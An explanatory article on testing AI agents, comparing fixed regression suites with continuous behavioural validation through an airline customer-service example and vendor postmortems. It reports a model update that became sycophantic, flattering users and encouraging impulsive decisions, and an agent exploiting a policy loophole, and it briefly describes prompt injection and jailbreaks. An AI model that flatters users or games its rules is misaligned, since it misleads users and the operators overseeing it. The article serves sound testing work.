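# Testing AI agents: fixed regression suites and continuous behavioural validation

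## How agents work and what a regression test checks

Regression testing means rerunning old tests after a change to software to check whether the change broke something that used to work. Software teams have relied on it for decades, and many now apply it to AI agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions, such as booking a flight, issuing a refund or editing a file, as well as write text. Regression testing is harder with agents because it was designed for more predictable programs, and an agent may do the same job differently from one day to the next. Continuous behavioural validation is a broader approach in which testers examine how the agent acts before and after release, and update their scenarios as the agent and its use change.

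### An airline's customer-service agent

One example is the mock airline in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which has 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. Language models act as its customer service agents. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) later provided a tidied version of the airline's rules.

The agent has tools for looking up customers, reservations and flights. Other tools book a trip, cancel it, or change its flights, cabin, passengers or bags. The agent can also send a travel certificate as compensation or transfer the customer to a human. Refunds follow from cancellations and go back to the original payment method within five to seven business days. The software around the model is called the harness. It consists of the tools, the memory, the control loop and the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions that the model receives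 before each conversation.

The airline's policy is written in the system prompt as a few pages of plain English. Before any change to a booking, the agent must list the details and get an explicit yes. If the customer has already flown part of the trip, the agent cannot cancel it and must hand the case to a human. Otherwise it may cancel on any of four grounds: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class, or the customer has insurance that covers the reason. The cancellation tool checks none of these conditions, which a programmer would have written into the code of a conventional booking system. Quan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgenTest* that a model may follow such a rule in one conversation and break it in the next. The line between what the policy permits and what it forbids is called the policy boundary.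 For example, the agent may cancel an uninsured economy booking 23 hours after it was made, but not two hours later.

Yao and colleagues show a successful run in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, booked a flight for Mia Li, a customer played by a second language model from a script the agent could not see. The script called for a one-way economy flight from New York to Seattle on 20 May, leaving no earlier than 11 a.m., with three bags and no insurance. The agent asked for Mia's user ID and trip details, then looked up her profile, which listed gold membership, two travel certificates and two credit cards. It found two direct flights, at 1 a.m. and 6 a.m., but Mia turned both down. It then searched for connecting flights and found an evening route through Atlanta for $255. At the end, the database held that booking with three free bags, paid for with $250 from the larger certificate and $5 from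 a credit card.

Most of that result depends on the policy, which allows only one certificate per reservation and gives a gold member in economy three free bags. The agent has to work out the baggage allowance itself and enter the number of bags to charge for.

In testing, a scenario consists of the starting state, the customer or event, and the behaviour that the rules require or forbid. A run is one attempt at a scenario, and a trace is the full record of its messages, tool calls, results and changes of state. A grader is the code, model or person that decides whether the run was acceptable. In this case, the grader is code that compares the final database with the expected one and checks the agent's replies for required facts.

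### What a regression test assumes

The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), which sets exams for testers, separates two jobs that follow a repair. In ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), confirmation testing checks whether the repair worked, and regression testing checks whether it caused failures elsewhere. The classical regression test has a fixed input, an expected output and a verdict of pass or fail. Suppose the airline had programmed its cancellation rule:

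*cancellable = nothing flown yet AND (booked within 24 hours OR cancelled by the airline OR business class OR (insured AND reason covered))*

A test gives the function an uninsured economy booking, made three days ago by a customer whose plans have since changed. The expected output is "no". Months later, a programmer edits the function to add a cabin class and reruns the test. If the output is now "yes", the edit has broken the rule. A regression suite is a fixed set of such cases, rerun after each change.

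A failed test shows that an edit broke something only if the program behaves the same way each time, somebody knows the right answer, and nothing but the code has changed. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviews 262 papers on validating agents and lists five mismatches with classical testing. The list is the paper's own synthesis, not a measurement, but much of it holds for the airline agent.

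*Chronicle* (2026) gives three reasons why rerunning an agent rarely reproduces an earlier run. Model output can differ even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from the choice of words. Tools read outside data that has since changed. Retries and routing alter how many times a step runs. The airline agent might offer the Atlanta route at once on Monday and ask about price first on Tuesday, and both would be fine. But a failure on Tuesday may also be due to chance, so *AgentAssay* (2026) defines a regression as a statistically significant drop in quality, which takes repeated runs to establish. Mirto and colleagues concede that testers of concurrent and distributed software have long dealt with varying results.

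It is harder to ensure that each test has a known right answer. Yao and colleagues wrote each customer's script, tried it out and rewrote it until the policy allowed only one outcome. That is why Mia's script specifies, more precisely than real customers do, which certificate to use and which card should cover the rest.

Even a precise script can allow an answer its author did not think of. In the earlier example, the agent cannot cancel the three-day-old economy booking directly. But *GRADUS* (2026) points out that the agent can upgrade the booking to business class, and business reservations can always be cancelled. An agent that offers the customer this route breaks no written rule, yet it fails a test that expects a refusal. The policy leaves open whether the airline wants its agent to do this. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a similar, actual case in which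 one of the company's own models, Claude Opus 4.5, found a loophole in a flight-booking task from τ²-bench. The model failed the test as written but got the customer a better result.

Ambiguous wording causes another problem. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) discusses a regular member with a business-class ticket and a delayed flight. Business passengers qualify for compensation only if they want to change or cancel their reservation, and this customer does not clearly ask to do either. The correct outcome in the benchmark is that the agent offers no compensation. The paper argues that offering it is also a defensible reading of the policy. That seems right only if the customer has asked for compensation, because under the published policy the agent should not volunteer it.

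### What can change an agent's behaviour

Programmers usually run regression tests after editing code, out of a habit of assuming that faults come from code changes. The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-1, as quoted in imbus' *regression testing* glossary entry, defines regression testing more broadly, as testing after modifications to an item "or to its operational environment". Testing an agent only after code edits misses many faults that have other causes.

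| What changes | Example at the airline | Who or what causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A new sentence about being "flexible" with upset customers | The airline's staff |
| Model version | The provider updates the model behind the agent | The provider, sometimes without notice |
| Tools | The flight search returns prices in a new format | The airline's engineers or a supplier |
| Memory | The agent keeps a note that a customer "usually gets a waiver" | The agent's own earlier runs |
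| Data | A storm puts hundreds of flights into "delayed" | Events |
| Users | Travellers share a phrase that seems to win refunds | The public |

Only the first three rows necessarily involve someone editing software, and the airline may not hear about an edit to the model. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual trial in which several versions of Claude wrote code on request. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests that the provider probably made an unannounced change, but ordinary variation between runs would explain the result equally well, and a single rerun is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

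Airlines can limit the problem by pinning the model, which means asking the provider for one named version, and rerunning the tests after any update, as *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen regression suite that runs automatically when the model, the prompts, the retrieved documents or their ranking change. It compares each new version with the old one for breaches of constraints, such as a weakened refusal, and does not require identical text. This is a sensible adaptation, but it still depends on somebody knowing that a change has happened, and airlines get no notice when customers start asking for different things.

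### Capability evaluations and regression evaluations

A fixed set of tasks can measure an agent's capabilities or check for regressions. In its January 2026 guide, Anthropic distinguishes these two uses of an evaluation, or "eval", meaning a test of an AI system. A capability evaluation measures what the agent can do well. It should start with a low pass rate, on tasks the agent struggles with, so that the team has something to improve. A regression evaluation checks whether the agent still handles what it used to handle, and its pass rate should be close to 100%.

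The same task can be a capability evaluation at first and a regression test later. In 2024 GPT-4o completed only about 35% of Yao and colleagues' airline tasks, so a team building on that model could use them as a capability evaluation but would learn little from one more failure. Once an agent passes such tasks regularly, they can "graduate", as Anthropic puts it, into the regression suite. From then on, a drop in the score is a warning of a possible regression, but the suite no longer measures progress because an agent that already passes everything cannot score higher.

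A suite that grows through graduation consists of tasks that somebody thought of and the agent has learned to pass. It is good at detecting when the agent loses those abilities, but it provides little evidence about how the agent handles requests that nobody has made into tasks.

### Two meanings of "emergent"

People often call behaviour outside the suite "emergent", sometimes meaning only that the testers did not foresee it. For example, an agent might upgrade a ticket in order to cancel it. The testers could have found this possibility by reading the policy carefully, without running the agent. Once someone writes it down, it becomes an ordinary test case and is no longer emergent in this sense.

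The word can also mean behaviour that arises only when parts of a system interact, which is how Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) use it in *AI Assurance*. They describe planning, retrieval, synthesis and formatting agents that each work properly alone but together produce a result nobody wanted. One reason is that the agents communicate in ordinary language, so context can be lost at a handoff, when one agent passes a task to another.

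Suppose the airline runs one agent for chat and another for e-mail, and a gold member complains to both about the same cancelled flight. The policy allows a certificate of $100 per passenger. Each agent confirms the facts and sends a certificate, so the airline pays twice. Neither agent has broken a written rule, and testing either one alone would not reveal the problem.

An experienced tester might well predict the double payment, so it helps to separate the two meanings. "Emergent behaviour" is more useful as a description of the system than of what the testers failed to foresee, because it then suggests a remedy, which is testing the parts together. The parts need not all be agents. Mirto and colleagues locate many failures in the way a planner, memory, tools and users combine.

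### Continuous behavioural validation

ISTQB distinguishes verification, which checks a system against its specified requirements, from validation, which checks whether it meets the needs of its users and other stakeholders where it operates. For the airline, verification includes checking that the cancellation tool marks a reservation as cancelled, while validation includes checking that stranded customers get everything the policy entitles them to and nothing it forbids.

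Behavioural validation applies that second kind of check to an agent's conduct. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for agents in drug development, lists possible methods: reviewing traces, running scenarios, adversarial testing and, where no agreed answer exists, expert judgement. Some of these will be stress tests, which check whether the agent still follows its rules under pressure, near a limit or when something fails. The airline's testers might have a simulated user ask for the same forbidden refund five times, or make the flight search fail halfway through a rebooking.

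Continuous validation carries on after release. A team may begin with a canary release, which sends a small share of live traffic to a new version before everyone gets it. Afterwards the team watches for drift, a change in live behaviour over time, whether or not anyone changed the agent on purpose. ISTQB's *CTAI Syllabus v2.0*, its 2026 course on testing AI, calls for regular evaluation of a model in use and notes that acceptance criteria for AI often have to be statistical or based on thresholds. The airline might accept an agent that words its apologies in many different ways and still set a very low limit on refunds outside the policy.

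Continuous behavioural validation includes regression tests. Parts of the airline's system are ordinary software, and a fixed input with a fixed expected output is the right test for them. For example, if the agent enters a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the booking tool should return an error. The agent as a whole also needs fixed scenarios, because if the testers replaced every scenario each month, they could not tell whether a lower score came from a worse agent or a harder test. Regression tests cover only known cases, but they give the team a stable point of comparison. Badagi and colleagues, who argue strongly that a single check before release is not enough, go too far in calling continuous regression testing of prompts the only reliable defence against silent degradation. The team can add new scenarios to the suite as they prove useful. Once the airline has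 found and fixed the double certificate, for example, it should test that case after every later change.

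## Why fixed test suites miss failures

According to Anthropic's guide to evals, fixed suites can cover thousands of tasks without involving real users. They also give the team a baseline for response time, cost and error rates. When a better model comes out, a team with a suite can switch within days instead of the weeks of testing it might otherwise need.

Suites also preserve the lessons of past failures. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* advises teams to add a test after every production incident. CI, or continuous integration, means checking software automatically whenever somebody changes it. The team that owned the incident writes the test, which then stays in the suite. Writing it can be hard. *Chronicle* points out that existing tools can record or score a failed run, but do not let a developer change one component of the recorded run while keeping everything else fixed. The airline's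 testers may have to rebuild the situation by hand, and they can easily leave out the detail that caused the failure.

Even when a suite does all of this well, an agent can pass every test while customers still run into trouble. There are at least five reasons, and they often combine.

### How failures get past a suite

The simplest reason is that the suite has no test for the situation. Suppose the airline has tests for insured customers who cancel because of illness, and others for customers who have already flown the first leg of a trip. It has no test for an insured customer who flies out, falls ill and wants to cancel the flight home. The policy requires the agent to hand this case to a human, but the agent cancels the flight because the insurance is valid and covers illness. Three membership levels, three cabins, insurance or none, and a trip either begun or not already make 36 combinations,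 and unusual requests add more. A suite that tests each agent alone will also miss failures that arise between agents, such as the double certificate.

Other faults appear only in long conversations, or in ones that the customer leaves and resumes. A typical test conversation, like Mia Li's booking, starts with no history and ends within minutes. A real customer might tell the agent not to use a certain credit card, go into a meeting, and come back three hours later to confirm the booking. If the harness has deleted the older messages to save money, the agent may charge that card. Anthropic's guide gives a related example from Qodo, which makes code-review software. Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because it had tested the model on one-step coding tasks, and the model had improved on longer ones. Tests that miss an improvement on long tasks would probably miss a decline as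 well.

A suite may contain the right situation and still be too insensitive to show the fault. Suppose that 6 of the airline's 200 scenarios involve partly flown trips, and a change to the prompt makes the agent fail three of them. The overall score drops by 1.5 percentage points, which the team could easily mistake for ordinary variation. *CASPER* (2026), a method for deciding which regression tests to run first, groups tests that behave alike and uses logs of the agent's behaviour to pick the groups that a change has most likely harmed. Grouping helps because a single average can blur differences between kinds of task. In the small trial in *Test Before You Deploy*, database and login functions mostly held steady across several versions of Claude, while tasks involving structured data changed a good deal.

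Graders can also miss failures that don't affect the final result. If the airline's agent searches the wrong date, notices and searches again, the final booking is correct and the test passes, although the customer has waited twice as long. Anthropic's evaluations missed a decline that users had noticed during server faults in August and September 2025. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives as one reason that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Some policy breaches also leave no trace in the final state.

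Even a correct final result may fall short of what people want. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real programming problems with automated tests that decide whether an agent's fix works. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research group METR asked maintainers of the software projects to review fixes that had passed these tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of them. They did not know whether a human or an AI had written each fix, and METR adjusted the results for how they judged the projects' own human-written fixes.

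The agent in the test may also differ from the one that customers use. The airline's test database answers every query immediately, but the live one times out when a storm sends thousands of people to it, so the agent may first encounter a half-finished search while helping a stranded passenger. Anthropic's guide recommends keeping the two set-ups roughly the same, but some faults arise only in the live system. According to the company's postmortem, a routing error began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs on 5 August 2025. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server, and follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got poor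 answers repeatedly. Anthropic then promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

Finally, a team can tune its agent to the suite. Suppose the airline's staff edit the prompt until the agent passes all 200 scenarios, and nearly all the refund scenarios feature customers who have no right to a refund. The agent may then refuse refunds to almost everyone and still get an excellent score. Anthropic's guide describes the same danger with web search. If a team tests only questions that need a search, its agent may end up searching for almost everything, so Anthropic's team also included questions the model should answer from memory.

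Coding benchmarks offer some evidence that models do worse on unfamiliar tasks. In Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, a harder set of programming problems, two 2025 models scored lower on private commercial code they had not seen before. Claude Opus 4.1's score fell from 22.7% to 17.8%, and GPT-5's fell from 23.1% to 14.9%. Tuning may not explain the whole drop, because private code may be harder to work on. But a team that keeps editing its prompt against the same 200 conversations should expect its agent to do somewhat worse on new ones.

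### The Claude Code postmortem of April 2026

Several of these causes occurred together in the spring of 2026 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Users complained for weeks that it had become worse. On 23 April, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three separate changes. The changes also affected two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork. Customers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API were not affected, because the faults were in the harness and its settings.

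The first change was to reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model reasons before it acts. Claude Code had used high effort by default since Opus 4.6 came out in February, and some users waited so long that the screen seemed frozen. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium. In internal tests, medium effort had slightly reduced intelligence but greatly shortened waits on most tasks, and the company judged the change worth making. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, and on 7 April the company reversed the change.

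Anthropic's internal evaluations detected a loss of quality in the reasoning effort problem, but the company underestimated how much its users would mind. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, a news report on the postmortem, wrongly concludes that the evaluations caught none of the three problems.

The second change, on 26 March, introduced a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation history, so that the reasons for each edit remain available to the model. Anthropic also stores recently processed text in a cache, which makes the next request cheaper. After a long pause, the cache no longer holds the conversation, and the system has to process all of it again. The engineers therefore decided that Claude Code would clear the old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, and then carry on as normal.

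Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, so each new request kept only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current task was lost. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had started, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The clearing also caused repeated cache misses, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

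This bug got through human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments made it even harder to reproduce. One affected message queues on internal servers only. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the version that customers had. The team needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

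Anthropic describes these stale sessions as a corner case. In a post also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) counted 11 of them open on his computer. He estimated that he spends more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones. One programmer's habits are weak evidence about the average user, but leaving a session open over lunch is not unusual. A test could have moved the clock forward an hour and sent several more messages, although the display experiment might have hidden the bug from that test too.

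The third change went out on 16 April with Opus 4.7, a new model that tended to write at length. Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions in the evaluations the team chose to run. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each (ablation). One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

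A 3% drop on one evaluation is modest, and Anthropic attributes the damage to the instruction combined with other prompt changes. Still, of the three cases, this is the clearest example of a release that a wider suite would probably have prevented. The airline could easily make the same mistake by telling its agent to keep replies under 50 words. Most conversations would improve, but the agent might leave out the fare difference when it asks customers to confirm a change.

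The three changes affected different users on different dates, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not tell them from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's use reproduced the problems. Some of the best evidence came from outside the company. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that the agent had shifted from researching before editing towards editing first. The postmortem does not confirm every claim in her audit, but the symptoms fit the causes Anthropic identified. Some users doubted the company's motives, and one suspected it had cleared old reasoning more to cut costs than to reduce waiting.

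Anthropic promised several changes in response. More of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code. Every change to the system prompt will go through broad evaluations for each model, and engineers will continue to test the effect of individual lines. Changes that might reduce intelligence will get broader evaluations, a gradual release and a soak period, in which a change runs for a while before it is released further. The company is also improving its automated code reviewer. When given the code from all the relevant repositories, the reviewer found the reasoning bug when running on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6. These measures address the narrow evaluations and the mismatch between internal and public versions. Anthropic did not specifically promise to test long or resumed sessions, although soak periods should give faults in those sessions more time to appear.

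### OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a faulty update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT after its tests came out well. The model had become sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through testing.

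OpenAI had checked the model with fixed evaluations, hands-on sessions by experts, safety tests, and an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. The fixed evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some experts felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over the experts' impressions and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Although OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discourage sycophancy, none of the evaluations it used to decide on the release measured it.

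The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI edited the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Its early assessment was that several changes to training had together caused the problem, though each had looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up.

The A/B test was a poor safeguard here because people often approve of flattery. An airline that judged its agent by customer satisfaction would have the same problem. An agent that gives out travel certificates too freely would please customers in a short trial, and the cost would appear later in the accounts.

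OpenAI's remedies included evaluations for sycophancy, an optional early trial for users who want to give feedback, and more weight for hands-on testing. The company also decided that problems of behaviour or personality could block a release even when the measurements looked good. This last change matters most, because a larger test suite doesn't help if the company overrules the warnings it gets. OpenAI's experts had noticed a possible problem before release, and Anthropic's tests had shown that lower reasoning effort made results worse, but both companies decided to go ahead.

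### The arithmetic of rare failures

Some failures are so rare that even a suite with the right scenarios, a realistic set-up and a reliable grader will probably miss them. Suppose an agent fails on each run with probability *p*, and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

If the airline sees no failure in 300 runs, it can find an upper limit for *p* by setting the chance of that result to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.0099, so the airline can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of runs gives approximately the same limit.

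A limit of 1% is less comforting than it sounds. It leaves room for up to 1,000 failures in 100,000 conversations. Now suppose the true rate is 0.1%, or one conversation in a thousand. The chance of missing the failure entirely falls slowly as the airline adds runs:

| Test runs | Chance of seeing no failure at a true rate of 0.1% |
|---:|---:|
| 100 | 90% |
| 500 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% |

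So the airline is more likely than not to miss this failure in 500 runs, even though it would occur about 100 times in 100,000 live conversations.

These figures apply only to situations like those the airline sampled. If its 300 runs consist of 30 scenarios repeated ten times each, they provide good evidence about those 30 scenarios and almost none about others, such as a passenger falling ill halfway through a trip. Rerunning the suite every night for a year would not change that. Customers' habits can also change after the test, and a request that used to come up once a month may become common.

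Choosing the right situations to test can reveal failures more effectively than adding runs, but it is hard to know which situations to choose. If 1% of conversations involve a partly flown trip, and the agent mishandles one in ten of these, the overall failure rate is again 0.1%, and 500 randomly chosen conversations will miss the problem 61% of the time. But 30 runs aimed at partly flown trips will miss it only about 4% of the time, because 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04.

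Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, show how to estimate some failures before they happen. For each test query, they measured the probability that the model would respond with a particular unwanted behaviour, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the number of queries grew, and they used this trend to forecast the behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. This gets more information from each query than a pass or fail result. An airline using this method would still need to know which behaviour to look for, and its test queries would have to resemble those of real customers.

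### What open-source projects test

Anthropic and OpenAI run far more tests than a typical software team can. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) looked at what smaller and more varied teams do. They searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for agent projects with at least 100 stars, which users give to show interest. Each project had to work with a language model, include software that others could run or install, and let the model take at least one kind of action, such as editing files or running commands. This left 157 projects, as they stood in May 2026.

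Reviewers read each project's documentation, code, settings and tests. They recorded where the agent could act, what controls limited it, what tests existed, and how a chain of ordinary steps might lead to a sensitive action. They had to support every label with evidence from the project's files. The table below shows the results for testing, with airline examples added for illustration. A project can appear in more than one row.

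| Type of test | Projects | Share | What it might check at the airline |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Conventional tests | 137 | 87.3% | The booking tool rejects an unknown payment method |
| Security or safety tests | 95 | 60.5% | The agent cannot open another customer's reservation |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or red-team-like tests | 78 | 49.7% | The agent completes a whole rebooking correctly |
| Prompt-injection, jailbreak or other adversarial tests | 8 | 5.1% | The agent ignores an instruction hidden in an e-mail to issue a refund |

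Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, while a jailbreak is a message written to make a model abandon its rules.

Conventional tests are well worth having because, as Dai and colleagues note, many agent failures begin as ordinary software bugs, such as a program misreading the input to a tool or failing to save a setting. The shortage of adversarial tests is harder to defend. The reviewers found 45 projects in which a web page, file or other untrusted material could influence a later action. Of the projects that needed adversarial tests, 97.8% had none, which means all but one if the figure refers to those 45.

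The study counts what is visible in the projects' files and does not measure whether it works. A project's security tests may be bad, and a team may keep its adversarial tests private so that attackers cannot study them. Coding and browser agents make up much of the sample, so the results could be quite different for a commercial airline's agent. The researchers also did not calculate how often two reviewers would independently give the same label. Disagreements over labels might change some of the percentages, but they are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as that between 87% and 5%.

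*An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar imbalance in the unit tests of 39 frameworks for building agents and 439 applications. Predictable parts, such as tools and workflows, received more than 70% of the testing effort. The model's planning received less than 5%, and prompts appeared in only about 1% of tests. Some imbalance is natural because unit tests suit predictable code, and teams may evaluate their prompts by other means. But a team with no tests for its prompts would have little chance of noticing a fault like the one caused by Claude Code's word limit.

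### The objection that none of this is new

In *Turns Out Testing is Hard*, Keith Klain (2026), who writes about software testing, accuses Dai and colleagues of "novelty laundering" in their study of 157 projects. He uses the term to mean renaming an old idea and presenting it as a discovery. Dai and colleagues conclude that testers should follow an agent's actions all the way through tools, permissions, stored data and outside services. Klain replies that testers already call this system testing. He suggests that developers may not know that they need such tests or how to write them, or that people are building agents faster than they are learning to understand them.

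He is right about much of this. Experienced testers have long known about missing combinations, unrealistic test environments and products tuned to pass their tests. The bug that erased Claude's reasoning was an ordinary programming error in session-management code. A tester who had worked on online shops, where customers abandon a basket and come back the next day, might well have thought to check for it. Several of the examples Dai and colleagues give, such as a control that covers one route to a file but not another, would be familiar to any security tester, although they describe many of the gaps they found as specific to agents.

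The word limit in Claude Code's prompt is a better candidate for a new kind of failure. When a programmer edits conventional code, a tester can usually trace which functions use it and choose the tests accordingly. A tester can't trace the effects of an instruction to write less in this way. The limit was meant to shorten the agent's messages, but it made the agent worse at programming. Nobody could have established that by reading the instruction, so Anthropic had to remove lines from the prompt and measure the results. The airline's testers face the same problem whenever someone adds a friendly phrase to the prompt, because it could affect refunds, baggage or any other part of the agent's work.

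Variation between runs also makes testing harder, though other kinds of software have long had this problem. A tester may need dozens of runs to learn whether the friendly phrase did any harm, and must then judge conversations that are all worded differently. System testing helps the tester decide where to look, but is less useful for deciding whether the agent has got worse when 47 out of 50 conversations are acceptable, down from 49 last week.

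## Writing scenarios and building the test environment

Deciding what to test mostly means choosing scenarios, and a scenario needs more than an opening message. For example, an insured customer flies out, falls ill and wants to cancel her flight home. The starting state is a reservation with insurance, an outbound flight that has already departed and a return flight in two days. The customer knows her reservation number but doesn't mention that she has already flown out unless the agent asks. The agent must transfer her to a human, and it must not call the cancellation tool or promise a refund.

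To check that a scenario is clear enough, Anthropic's guide to evals suggests asking whether two experts working separately would reach the same verdict on a run. The guide also recommends writing a reference solution, a known correct result that every grader accepts. For the sick passenger, this would be a short series of tool calls ending in a transfer. If a strong model fails a task every time over many runs, the tester should first suspect a fault in the task.

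Writing scenarios also shows where the policy is unclear. The airline's testers may discover that nobody has decided whether a customer who missed the first flight has "already flown part of the trip". The airline then has to decide, which is useful even if the agent never meets such a customer.

Some teams use a much simpler format. In July 2026 the software company Red Hat published an example file for a customer-support agent, in which each entry holds one message, the tools the agent should call and a few words that should appear in the reply. The message "Hello" should trigger no tools, because an agent that searches the web in response to a greeting wastes money and gives odd answers. Red Hat also keeps hostile messages in a data file, so a tester can add a new attack by adding a line. This works well for single requests, but the example format has no place for a starting state or a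 customer's second message, so it could not describe the case of the sick passenger.

### Where scenarios come from

The natural starting point is the airline's written policy, which a tester can go through sentence by sentence, writing at least one scenario in which a rule permits an action and another in which it forbids the action. Software can do part of this work. For example, Quan and colleagues' AgenTest extracts rules from the policy. Either way, the scenarios cover only situations that the policy's writers thought of.

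Hazard analysis starts from the harm instead. The testers list what the airline most wants to avoid, such as a stranded passenger, a refund to the wrong person or a leaked address, and work back to what the agent would have to do to cause it. One established method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), comes from safety engineering. It considers four ways in which an action can be dangerous, and the airline can apply them to each of the agent's tools. With the cancellation tool, they might give:

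| How the action goes wrong | Scenario for the airline |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't take it | The agent tells the customer that the trip is cancelled but never calls the tool |
| The agent takes it when it shouldn't | The customer asks what cancelling would cost, and the agent cancels |
| The timing or order is wrong | The agent cancels the old flight before checking that the new one has seats |
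| It stops too soon or goes on too long | A family has three reservations, and the agent cancels two |

The airline's policy has no rule about the order in which to cancel and rebook, so a tester working only from the policy would probably miss the third scenario.

Past failures are the quickest source of scenarios. Anthropic recommends starting with the checks that developers already do by hand before a release, then going through the bug tracker and support requests, beginning with the problems that affect users most. It considers 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures a good start, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects that even a small set will show. A mature agent needs more and harder tasks. Non-programmers can write tasks too, and at the airline the staff who take over transferred conversations probably know best what goes wrong.

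Reported failures are a biased sample, however, because a customer who is wrongly refused a refund will complain, but one who wrongly receives it usually won't. To help correct this, testers can read a random selection of traces from live conversations and turn the unreported errors and unexpected requests they find into tests. They need to remove names, card numbers and other personal details first, but keep whatever made the conversation difficult, such as a customer changing her mind twice.

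Finally, a language model can write scenarios. It may produce several hundred in an hour, many of them near-duplicates, and someone still has to check that the expected results are right.

### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448 (2022), a standard for road vehicles, offers a good way to compare these sources. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns harm that can occur when no part has broken. For example, an automatic braking system may work as designed and still fail to recognise a pedestrian against a low sun. The airline's agent has much the same problem, because the cancellation tool works correctly even when the agent uses it to cancel a booking that should have been left alone.

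The standard divides scenarios according to whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and whether the developers know about them. Developers can test and fix the known hazardous scenarios. They have to search for the unknown ones, for instance by driving long distances on public roads or running randomised simulations, and each one they find joins the known group. The aim is to reduce both groups until the remaining risk is acceptable, which does not require finding every hazard.

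| Source of scenarios | Hazards it reaches well | Hazards it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Breaches of a rule in the policy | Harm that breaks no rule, such as two certificates for one cancelled flight |
| Hazard analysis | Harm that the team can imagine from the agent's tools | Surprising behaviour by customers or by the model |
| Past incidents | Failures that somebody noticed and reported | Errors in the customer's favour, and failures that haven't happened yet |
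| Live traces | Unreported failures and unexpected requests | Rare events, and anything that current customers don't ask for |
| Automatic generation | Unusual combinations of known conditions | Conditions missing from the material the generator receives |

Rules and incidents mostly yield hazards that somebody at the airline already knows about, so a team that draws only on them can build a large suite and still learn little about unknown hazards. Live traces are the best source for unknown hazards and also show roughly how often they occur. Suppose a tester reads 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds no new kind of failure. By the rule of three (three divided by the number of conversations), the airline can be 95% confident that new kinds occur in fewer than about one conversation in a thousand. This assumes that the tester would recognise a new failure and that next month's customers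 resemble this month's.

An agent that isn't yet in use has no live traces. Its developers can use records of how human staff handled similar requests, although people may write differently to a machine. They can also let colleagues try to break the agent for an afternoon, which is often an easy way to find hazards missing from the policy.

### Varying a scenario systematically

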